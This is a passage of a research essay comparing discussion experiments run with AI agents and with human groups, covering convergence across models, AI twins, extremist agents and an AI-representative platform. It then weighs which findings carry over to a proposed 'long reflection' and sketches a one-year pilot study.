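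Each group started with a spread (standard deviation) of 0.47. After discussion, the spread fell in all six models, to between 0.08 and 0.36. In the control, which had no discussion, the spread grew to 0.60 among GPT-4.1 agents but fell to 0.14 among Claude Opus 5 agents, close to the 0.16 that Opus agents reached with discussion. Without the control, the researchers would have credited discussion with a convergence that happened anyway. Human control groups in the Meta polls also converged, though far less.

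The researchers then gave agents firmer positions, with five strong supporters of subsidies and five strong opponents in each group. In the control, every agent stayed on its assigned side with all five models they tested.

| Model | Final spread without discussion | Final spread with discussion | Agents still on their assigned side after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 100% |
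| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.67 | 0.71 | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.59 | 0.50 | 97% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.58 | 0.39 | 90% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.41 | 0.18 | 60% |

After discussion, agents running on the first two models were still split into two camps. With Claude Opus 5, the split nearly disappeared, and half the agents moved by more than 0.5. Organizers of a deliberative poll might welcome such shifts. But if an agent is supposed to portray the head of a taxpayers' union who opposes public spending on principle, changing its position makes the simulation inaccurate.

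No group split into camps on its own. When all the agents started at 0 with neutral characters, they were still close together after 30 rounds, with a spread of about 0.03. Groups also didn't polarize when agents strongly favored arguments that matched their own views, or when each agent heard only the peer it found most compelling. Telling GPT-4.1 agents that they belonged to rival camps raised their spread to 0.58, which the researchers count as polarization. But the same agents had a spread of 0.60 when they answered alone, so the labels may only have stopped discussion from drawing them together.

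"Polarization" here means that a group splits apart. The experiment cannot test Sunstein's law because the starting views were balanced around the middle of the scale, so the groups had no lean for discussion to exaggerate.

### The same conversations with people and with AI

Chuang, Tu and colleagues (2025) compared AI groups with human ones in *DEBATE*. They put 2,788 Americans into 697 groups of four to discuss contested statements, such as one on whether euthanasia can be justified. Each person privately rated a statement from 1 to 6, chatted with the other three members one at a time, and rated it again. The researchers then built an AI "twin" of each participant from the person's demographic details, first rating, reasons and first public post, and had the twins hold the conversations.

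In the groups set aside for testing, the spread of private ratings fell by 0.10 points among people and by 0.34 among AI twins running on Llama-3.1-8B, a small model. The twins moved toward their partners' views too readily. One participant, who distrusted the mainstream news, still gave the lowest rating at the end, while that person's twin said it had changed its mind and gave the highest.

Training the model on transcripts of other human groups reduced the fall to 0.06, slightly less than the fall among people. It also brought individual opinions closer to those of the real participants, though errors remained. The improvement held for topics outside the training data.

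Longer debates don't necessarily produce much more agreement. *The Social Laboratory* (2025) reports on 362 debates between agents that were not told to agree. Their average agreement score was 0.88 after three rounds and 0.89 after seven, so most of the convergence came early, at least for the very small model tested.

Agents may be easier to persuade than people, but they are not necessarily more persuasive. *Beyond Static Responses* (2025) describes an experiment in which people and agents anonymously debated topics such as climate-conscious diets. The people were six times more likely than the agents to change one another's opinions. The agents ran on GPT-4 and Llama 2, and today's far stronger models may do better.

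### Trying to produce group polarization

Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models*, tried to reproduce group polarization in Sunstein's sense. They modeled their test on the 1969 experiment in which French students discussed their president. Four agents started with ratings of 0, 1, 2 and 3 (an average of 1.5) on a scale from −3 to +3 and talked until they agreed. Each agent then gave its own rating again.

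Without any added instruction, the average moved slightly toward the middle, by 0.09 points. The researchers then added one sentence, based on an explanation from research on people, to every agent's character description and compared the same discussion with and without it. They repeated this for 24 combinations of model and wording.

The researchers expected four of the sentences to increase polarization, but none clearly did. Telling agents to say what they really thought made the discussions two and a half times as long, but the ratings stayed near the middle. Telling them that they were more easily persuaded by new arguments raised the average by 0.19 points, which could have been chance. Telling them that they cared about the question lowered the average. Only the sentence about conformity, which said that an agent would rather not hold the group up, had a clear effect, lowering the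 average by 0.23 points as predicted.

The sentence about new arguments probably had little chance to work. Four copies of one model have learned the same arguments, so they have few new ones to offer one another. A better test would give each agent different facts, as hidden-profile experiments do with people.

It is also unclear how much polarization the simulation should have produced. Turner showed that convergence on a scale with endpoints could produce the French result, and Liu and colleagues did not run the same test on human groups.

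### One extremist among 104 agents

In the averaging model, a member who gives others no weight eventually brings everyone to their own view. If C's weight on its own view is 1, A and B both end at 0.9. Testing this on people would be difficult because it takes a large group and a few members who never change their view. *When Extremists Enter LLM Societies* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) simulated it with 104 agents in a network where each had about six neighbors. The researchers told a few agents to hold an extreme position permanently and recruit others.

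In one simulation of a financial crisis, agents rated from 1 to 7 how willing they were to withdraw their savings, sell investments and spread rumors, and how likely they thought an economic collapse was.

| Extremists among 104 agents | Average shift toward the extremists, all agents | Average shift, ordinary agents only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.80 points | 2.79 points |
| 5 | 2.83 points | 2.80 points |
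| 10 | 2.83 points | 2.76 points |

Shifts of nearly three points on a seven-point scale are very large, but one extremist had as much effect as ten, which is suspicious. Chen and colleagues measured the shift from a survey that the agents answered before they interacted, and they did not run the crisis without extremists. The alarming story, the other agents or the repeated questions may therefore have caused much of the shift. Alternatively, a single extremist's message may have spread through the whole network.

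The models also reacted differently. In a simulated election with five extremists, agents running on GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.6-Plus shifted by 2.8 to 2.9 points and stayed there. Agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 shifted by 2.5 points in the first round but then moved back, and by the fifth round their shift was only 0.9 points, a difference between the models that a one-round experiment would have missed.

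The researchers did include a proper control in a separate game, in which pairs of agents repeatedly chose whether to cooperate with or betray each other. Agents running on GPT-5.5 cooperated 95 percent of the time without extremists and 83 percent with them. Five agents who always betray would lower the rate by about 5 points on their own, so the other agents' reactions account for most of the drop.

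### Representatives who deliberate for absent people

AI representatives need to stay faithful to particular people. *Habermolt* describes a platform where a representative interviews its user and saves what it learns in a text file. At intervals the user sets, it looks through the open discussions and joins those on which it judges it has enough information. It writes an opinion on the user's behalf, ranks the group statements that representatives have proposed, and can add its own. The software combines the rankings to pick a winning statement. Users do not have to be present or even know about the discussion. They can correct any contribution later, and a weekly email shows them one that may misrepresent them.

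By May 2026 the platform had 159 representatives and 2,404 opinions, but its developers had not shown that those opinions were the users' own. Opinions that representatives wrote from memory were more alike (average similarity 0.745) than those written after interviewing the user on the topic (0.649). In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions from memory began with the same phrase. Representatives with longer files on their users did not write more distinctive opinions. The underlying model may be filling gaps in a user's file with its own views. However, only 33 opinions came from interviews, and users who take the time for one may differ from the rest.

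Corrections could reveal misrepresentation, but only 8 of 91 users had ever changed a recorded opinion. The others may have been satisfied or may never have looked. When a user changes an opinion, the platform does not record whether the representative got it wrong or the user changed their mind. Correcting the file also does not fix similar mistakes in earlier discussions.

The developers also tested whether the winning statements represented the group, but they used two AI models as judges instead of asking the users. Each model compared every winning statement with one that a language model had written in a single step, and chose the one that better fitted each representative's file and opinion. Counting only consistent answers, one model chose the winning statement 62 percent of the time and the other 93 percent. Because the two models differed so much, their judgments are a poor substitute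 for asking the users.

The developers could check the representatives directly by asking a sample of users to write their own opinion and rank the statements before they see what their representative did. They could then run the vote on both sets of rankings. This follows a standard from Jarrett and colleagues, which *Habermolt* cites, that a representative should lead the group to the same outcome the person would have.

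Even a representative that passed this test would report what its user thought before hearing the other side, whereas a deliberative poll records what people think afterward. Habermolt's representatives do not talk to one another, and its developers say they cannot yet tell whether the process changes users' minds. If representatives did debate, some models might give up their users' positions, as the Claude Opus 5 agents gave up their assigned ones. They would still represent their users faithfully only if the users would have changed their minds in the same way after hearing the same arguments, and the only way to find out is to put those arguments to the users.

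### How far simulations can stand in for people

Simulations cannot yet predict how much a rule will move a human group, and they cannot always predict the direction. The choice of model can affect the result more than the rule being tested. For example, a new discussion format might appear to reconcile opponents when tested on Claude Opus 5 agents but appear to do nothing when tested on GPT-4.1 agents. For the same reason, if agents don't polarize, that is weak evidence that people won't, since people arrive with different knowledge and a reputation to protect.

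The twins that Chuang and colleagues trained on human transcripts come closest to a substitute, but only for short chats among four strangers. To imitate a citizens' assembly that meets for months, researchers would need transcripts from many such assemblies, and few exist. Even when the twins converge as a human group does, they may do so for different reasons, so the match could fail if an organizer changes the rules.

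Simulations are more useful before a human experiment, when they can expose an ambiguous question or an agenda that leaves no time for the last topic. They can also show whether a proposed cause can produce an effect at all, which is how Liu and colleagues suggest using them. Researchers should run several models, vary the wording and include a no-discussion control. The strongest test of a simulation would be to publish its prediction before running the experiment with people.

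When the deliberators are AI agents, these experiments are direct evidence about them, even if the agents do not behave like human groups. But the evidence applies to the models tested, and developers replace models every few months, so an organizer would have to repeat the tests with each new version.

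## Judging which findings carry over to a long, AI-supported reflection

In its research agenda, quoted in MichaelA's *Quotes about the long reflection* (2020), the Global Priorities Institute, an Oxford research group, asks how a long reflection should be implemented. Experiments on juries, polls and assemblies could help answer that, but nobody seems to have used them to argue for or against a long reflection, so applying them to one is a new inference that no critic has yet examined. Rethink Priorities comes closest, recommending deliberative reforms to readers who care about future generations, but it focuses on present-day institutions. It also warns that researchers may have left disappointing results unpublished.

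### The dispute over the long reflection

Robin Hanson's *'Long reflection' is crazy bad idea* (2021) points out that irreversible change usually comes from many small choices that push in the same direction. American cities came to depend on cars because millions of people bought them, without anyone planning the result, and within a few decades it would have been extremely expensive to go back. Preventing such changes for centuries would require far tighter control of ordinary life than preventing a nuclear war, and Hanson thinks only a world government could do it. People who grew up in a static society devoted to discussing values might come to see it as ideal. If ending it required a strong consensus, a small group could block the ending forever. Hanson also quotes Felix Stocker, who asks why people who had managed a shared philosophy project for 10,000 years would ever want to stop.

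Wei Dai, who writes about philosophy and AI, argues in *The Long (Self-)Correction* (2026) that humans overrate their competence at philosophy, care more about status than they admit, and fall for flattery and plausible-sounding arguments. He doubts that more time to think, or AI that helps people think, would fix these flaws by itself. He still hopes for slow improvement, because people seem to have made progress on such flaws over a very long time.

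Ord answered both critics in the comments on *The Long (Self-)Correction*. He called Hanson's version a straw man because neither he nor MacAskill has proposed banning all new technology until the reflection ends. They would delay only radical steps, such as building superintelligent AI or spreading through the galaxy, and allow each one once its risk seemed low enough. This answers much of the objection about ordinary life. But somebody still has to decide which steps are radical, and the veto problem returns whenever somebody proposes allowing one.

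Ord agrees with much of what Dai says and sees the two proposals as parts of the same thing, but they disagree about timing. Ord would make humanity safe from catastrophe first and then reflect. Dai believes that safety arrives only when the correction is nearly complete, because flawed people may steer the process wrong or end it too early out of overconfidence. Ord expects such traps to develop slowly enough for people to notice and avoid them. The experiments give some reason to doubt this. When an AI steered groups that were dividing money among charities, participants reported more trust in the process, and people converging under pressure may feel that they are reaching agreement. Those discussions lasted only five minutes, though, and people with years to compare notes might do better.

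Ord's optimism rests on three thousand years of moral improvement through philosophy, politics and religion. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), which MacAskill co-wrote, treats that record as weak evidence, because people judge past progress by values they inherited from that history. Agreement can also follow pressure. The Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890, when the US government was pressing it hard to do so, and most Mormons now sincerely disapprove of the practice. Many people would call the new view an improvement, so even if pressure started the change, that does not settle whether it was drift.

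How much the experiments matter also depends on whether anybody would run the reflection. Ord is wary of a formal structure because he thinks it could make people more likely to get stuck. In his version, nobody draws lots or sets a voting rule for humanity, so the findings would apply only to the many committees and meetings inside the process. According to *Why viatopia is important*, MacAskill has also considered a global constitutional convention that keeps extending itself as its members discover more to think about. That body would need a membership, an agenda and a voting rule, so its organizers' choices would matter a great deal.

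### Five questions about each finding

A result from a weekend meeting may not hold in a process that lasts for years. Five questions help to judge whether it will.

1. **Does the effect come from limited information or from social motives?** If people lacked information, years of study and help from AI might remove the effect. If they wanted approval, time alone will not, but the effect may not appear in AI systems.
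2. **Does it hold when the same people go through the procedure again and again?** Most experiments ran once.
3. **Does it depend on an outside society?** People in a deliberative poll go home to friends and news that can undo what happened in the room. If everybody joins the reflection, nobody is outside it.
4. **Does it depend on an organizer who is more neutral than the participants?** A university can be fairly neutral about a bypass. Nobody is neutral about what is ultimately valuable, and that includes the companies that train AI moderators.
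5. **Can anyone check the answer?** A bridge that engineers design on false beliefs may fall down, but nothing so obvious happens when people adopt a mistaken view of the good life. MacAskill has suggested that free migration would provide some evidence, since people tend to move to societies they prefer.

Groups resisted anchoring on an outside number better for factual questions than for prices, where no member could prove a figure wrong. A reflection lasting years should therefore get rid of a false figure about how much energy the sun produces. An early proposal about how much an animal's suffering counts compared with a person's is more like a price, and it could influence the discussion throughout.

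The table applies the first four questions to nine findings. It leaves out the fifth because there is no reliable way to check a conclusion about ultimate value, whatever procedure produced it.

| Finding | Main cause | Holds when repeated? | Needs an outside society? | Needs a neutral organizer? | Carry it over? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private first judgments | Social motives | If newcomers keep joining | No | No | Yes |
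| Random assignment | Arithmetic | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Arguments from opposing sides | Limited information | Partly | No | Yes | Yes, with rival authors |
| Delayed public votes | Social motives | For each new question | No | No | Yes |
| Control groups | Arithmetic | Yes | Yes | No | For parts of the process |
| Jury voting rules | Social motives | Unlikely | Yes | No | No |
| Confidence in human moderators | Social motives | Unknown | Yes | Yes | No |
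| Slight moderation in polls | A mixture | Unknown | Yes | Yes | No |
| Effect sizes | A mixture | Unknown | Yes | Yes | No |

### Procedures worth keeping

**Private first judgments** keep the first speaker from swaying everyone else, and they take little effort however often a group uses them. They protect less in a long reflection, because members who have met for ten years can predict one another's answers and may all have read the same AI-written summary the night before. The practice still works if newcomers write down their views before they see any shared material. Copies of one AI model can give much the same opinion even when they answer privately, so the organizer has to use different models or give the copies different evidence.

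Random assignment does not depend on anybody's motives, and it works equally well for people and AI agents. Organizers can draw lots in public, so nobody has to trust them. But a lottery balances only the people in it, and it cannot include people not yet born or correct a mistake that everyone shares. Reseating people between sessions makes the tables less independent. With 100 people at ten tables, an idea from one table can reach about seven tables at the second session and all ten at the third. An organizer who wants to compare groups as separate pieces of evidence has to keep them apart.

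**Arguments from opposing sides** supply reasons that a like-minded group would not think of, and AI can now write a strong case for almost any view. However, someone has to decide which sides to include. There may also be arguments that people should not hear. Forethought worries about ideas so catching that most people who consider them adopt them and then find them hard to give up. A process lasting centuries would give such ideas many chances to spread. Still, a group that hears only its own side has little chance of correcting itself. The organizer can reduce this risk by letting rival groups write their own briefings, with AI systems they choose, instead of asking one neutral author to represent everyone.

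Delaying public votes keeps people from following an early majority. In British Columbia, assembly members still did not know after ten months how the others would vote, so secrecy can last for most of a year. But members of a permanent body could not hide their opinions for decades, and the public can fairly ask how they voted. Expecting to justify a vote also makes people more careful. A sensible rule would keep conclusions private until near the end of each question, then publish the votes with the reasons.

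A control group shows which changes would have happened without discussion, but a reflection that includes all of humanity cannot have one. If half the world reflected and the other half did not, the two halves would talk to each other, and the people left out would have good reason to complain. Control groups can still test parts of the process. For example, before a convention adopts an AI tool that summarizes debates, it could give the tool to a random half of its committees and compare their conclusions with those of the other half.

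### Findings to leave behind

Requiring unanimity does not work at a large scale, though jury research makes it attractive for irreversible decisions. Juries that needed unanimity listened to their minorities for longer, and an irreversible decision seems to deserve at least as much protection as a defendant. But if each member independently has a 1 percent chance of refusing to agree, a jury of twelve will agree about 89 percent of the time, while a convention of 1,000 will agree about once in 23,000 attempts. This is a simple form of Hanson's veto problem.

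Majority rules have the opposite weakness, because an irreversible proposal has to win only once. Suppose a convention votes every year on whether to allow some radical technology, and each year there is a 1 percent chance that a passing mood carries the proposal over the threshold. Over a century, the chance that it passes at least once is 63 percent. Jury experiments provide no guidance on repeated votes, since a jury decides its case once, but the idea of a higher threshold for acting than for waiting still applies. The convention could also require a proposal to pass several votes held years apart, which would filter out passing moods but would not stop a slow shift of opinion in one direction.

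Human moderators did well in Finland and in the Dallas poll that Fishkin and colleagues studied, but they worked with strangers for a few hours or days. A moderator who leads the same group for years will make friends and enemies and will probably form an opinion on the question. An AI moderator does not form these relationships, but using one model for every group would give them all the same bias. A long process could keep the rules about turn-taking and giving reasons and rotate both human and AI moderators.

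### Why nobody can multiply a weekend by a thousand

Even good measurements from short events are weak evidence about long ones. In the 21 deliberative polls that Luskin and colleagues pooled, discussion moved a group's average toward the middle by 0.022 on a scale from 0 to 1. If that happened at every meeting, a group that started at 0.70 would reach 0.50 after about nine meetings, regardless of the subject or the arguments. The slight moderation was measured in single events with balanced briefings and no group decision, but a reflection that aims for agreement, as Ord's does, would require a group decision.

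The polls also reduced the spread of opinion within groups by 0.013 on average. Suppose a group's views start with a spread of 0.25 and fall to 0.237 at the first meeting. At least three patterns fit that result:

- **Same amount:** every meeting removes another 0.013.
- **Same proportion:** every meeting removes 5.2 percent of whatever spread remains, since 0.013 is 5.2 percent of 0.25.
- **Recovery:** every meeting removes 5.2 percent, but before the next one the spread regains two thirds of the distance back to 0.25.

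| Spread after this many meetings | Same amount | Same proportion | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.237 | 0.237 | 0.237 |
| 5 | 0.185 | 0.191 | 0.231 |
| 10 | 0.120 | 0.147 | 0.231 |
| 20 | 0 | 0.086 | 0.231 |
| 50 | 0 | 0.017 | 0.231 |

In the first pattern, disagreement ends after about 19 meetings. In the second, about a third of it remains after 20 meetings. In the third, almost all of it remains, however long the group continues. You cannot distinguish these patterns from a single poll, because all three begin with the same row.

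The recovery rate in the example comes from America in One Room, where about two thirds of the average shift had faded ten months later. The spread of opinions may recover faster or slower than the average. If the whole society were reflecting, there might be nothing to pull people back to their old views, and the effects of successive meetings could accumulate.

Disagreement could also grow. Forethought compares moral reflection to a walk that is at least partly random. Two people who start together and each walk ten meters in any direction will still be close, but after 100 miles they may be very far apart. On this view, people today agree as much as they do partly because they have not reflected much. If each person's view moved by a typical 0.08 between meetings, in a direction unrelated to anyone else's, this would cancel the 5.2 percent reduction, and the spread would stay at 0.25.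 Larger moves would increase the spread. The size of the moves might depend on the AI. People who choose differently trained advisers could end up with very different values, while people who all rely on the same few models could become more alike.

Divergence would not necessarily be a failure. Forethought thinks that if only a narrow range of futures is very good, humanity is more likely to reach one through bargains between people with different values than through general agreement. A procedure that wore down disagreement might eliminate a correct minority view before its holders could bargain.

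Humanity would hold only one long reflection, so it could not rely on the movements of hundreds of groups to cancel out. In the polls, a typical group's average moved by 0.092. If each meeting moved a group by that much in a random direction, the group would typically be about 0.41 from its starting point after 20 meetings, enough to carry it from the middle of the scale nearly to one end. That estimate also assumes that the group forgets nothing and that its early conclusions do not shape its later ones, though they probably would. One commenter on *The Long (Self-)Correction* argues that the order in which people learn things affects everything they learn afterward, so slightly different versions of the same reflection could end in strong disagreement.

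### A pilot lasting one year

A year is far too short to imitate a long reflection, but twelve monthly rounds would be enough to distinguish some of these patterns. An organizer could recruit 880 people by lot. 480 of them would form 40 groups of twelve and meet online one afternoon a month, and the other 400 would only answer questionnaires. Every group would discuss the same question, such as how much a country should spend now to protect people who will live a century from now. Members would privately rate ten related proposals from 0 to 100.

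The groups would differ in three features, with half of the groups receiving each version by lot.

| Feature | One half | Other half |
|---|---|---|
| Moderator | A trained person | One of two AI models that the organizer keeps unchanged all year |
| End of each session | Private ratings only | A joint statement, then private ratings |
| Authors of the briefing | A team chosen by people who want to spend more | A team chosen by people who want to spend less |

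This gives eight combinations with five groups each. Both writing teams would have to present both sides. If groups with different briefings moved apart, the organizer would know that the writing teams had influenced the result even though each had tried to be fair. *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* investigates whether an online, AI-assisted moderator can produce some of the effects found in face-to-face polls. The pilot would also show whether such effects build up or fade over twelve rounds.

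Members would give their ratings at the start and end of every session. Comparing ratings from the end of one session with those from the start of the next would directly measure recovery between sessions. If the spread started at 0.25, by the end of the year it would be about 0.09 under the same-amount pattern, 0.13 under the same-proportion pattern and 0.23 with recovery. Answering 24 questionnaires may change people's views, so half of the 400 outsiders would answer just as often and the other half only at the start and end of the year. The organizer should also calculate the rank correlation from *Beyond Polarization* for members and outsiders, to see whether people's order changed.

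After the eighth session, four members of each group, chosen by lot, would leave, and four of the outsiders would replace them. Those who left would keep answering questionnaires at home. If their opinions soon returned to where they began and the remaining members' opinions did not, the group was probably keeping its members' views from reverting. The newcomers' opinions would show whether a group passes on its conclusions, and transcripts could show whether the newcomers changed their views after hearing reasons or only after learning what everyone else thought.

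Every three months, members would guess how far their group's average had moved since the start and in which direction. This would test Ord's expectation that people can notice slow traps. If most members of a group that had moved by 0.15 thought it had hardly moved, a longer process would need outside measurement because it could not rely on its members to notice the drift.

Each session could also include one question whose answer arrives later, such as next quarter's unemployment rate. Good forecasts would be little evidence that a procedure also produces good judgments about values, but if it made forecasts worse, the organizer would have a reason to distrust it on both kinds of question.

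A study with forty groups can detect only fairly large differences. If group averages vary over the year as much as they did in a single poll, comparing 20 groups with 20 others will usually detect a gap of about 0.10 on a 0 to 1 scale. Detecting a gap of 0.05 would take about 160 groups in total, and more if the averages vary more over the year.

Before the first session, the organizer should publish the predictions and explain how to interpret each outcome. The most important comparison is between groups that followed identical procedures. If these groups ended the year as far apart as groups with different procedures, chance events inside each group would matter more than the rules, and a single convention's conclusion would deserve little confidence even if its rules were well chosen.
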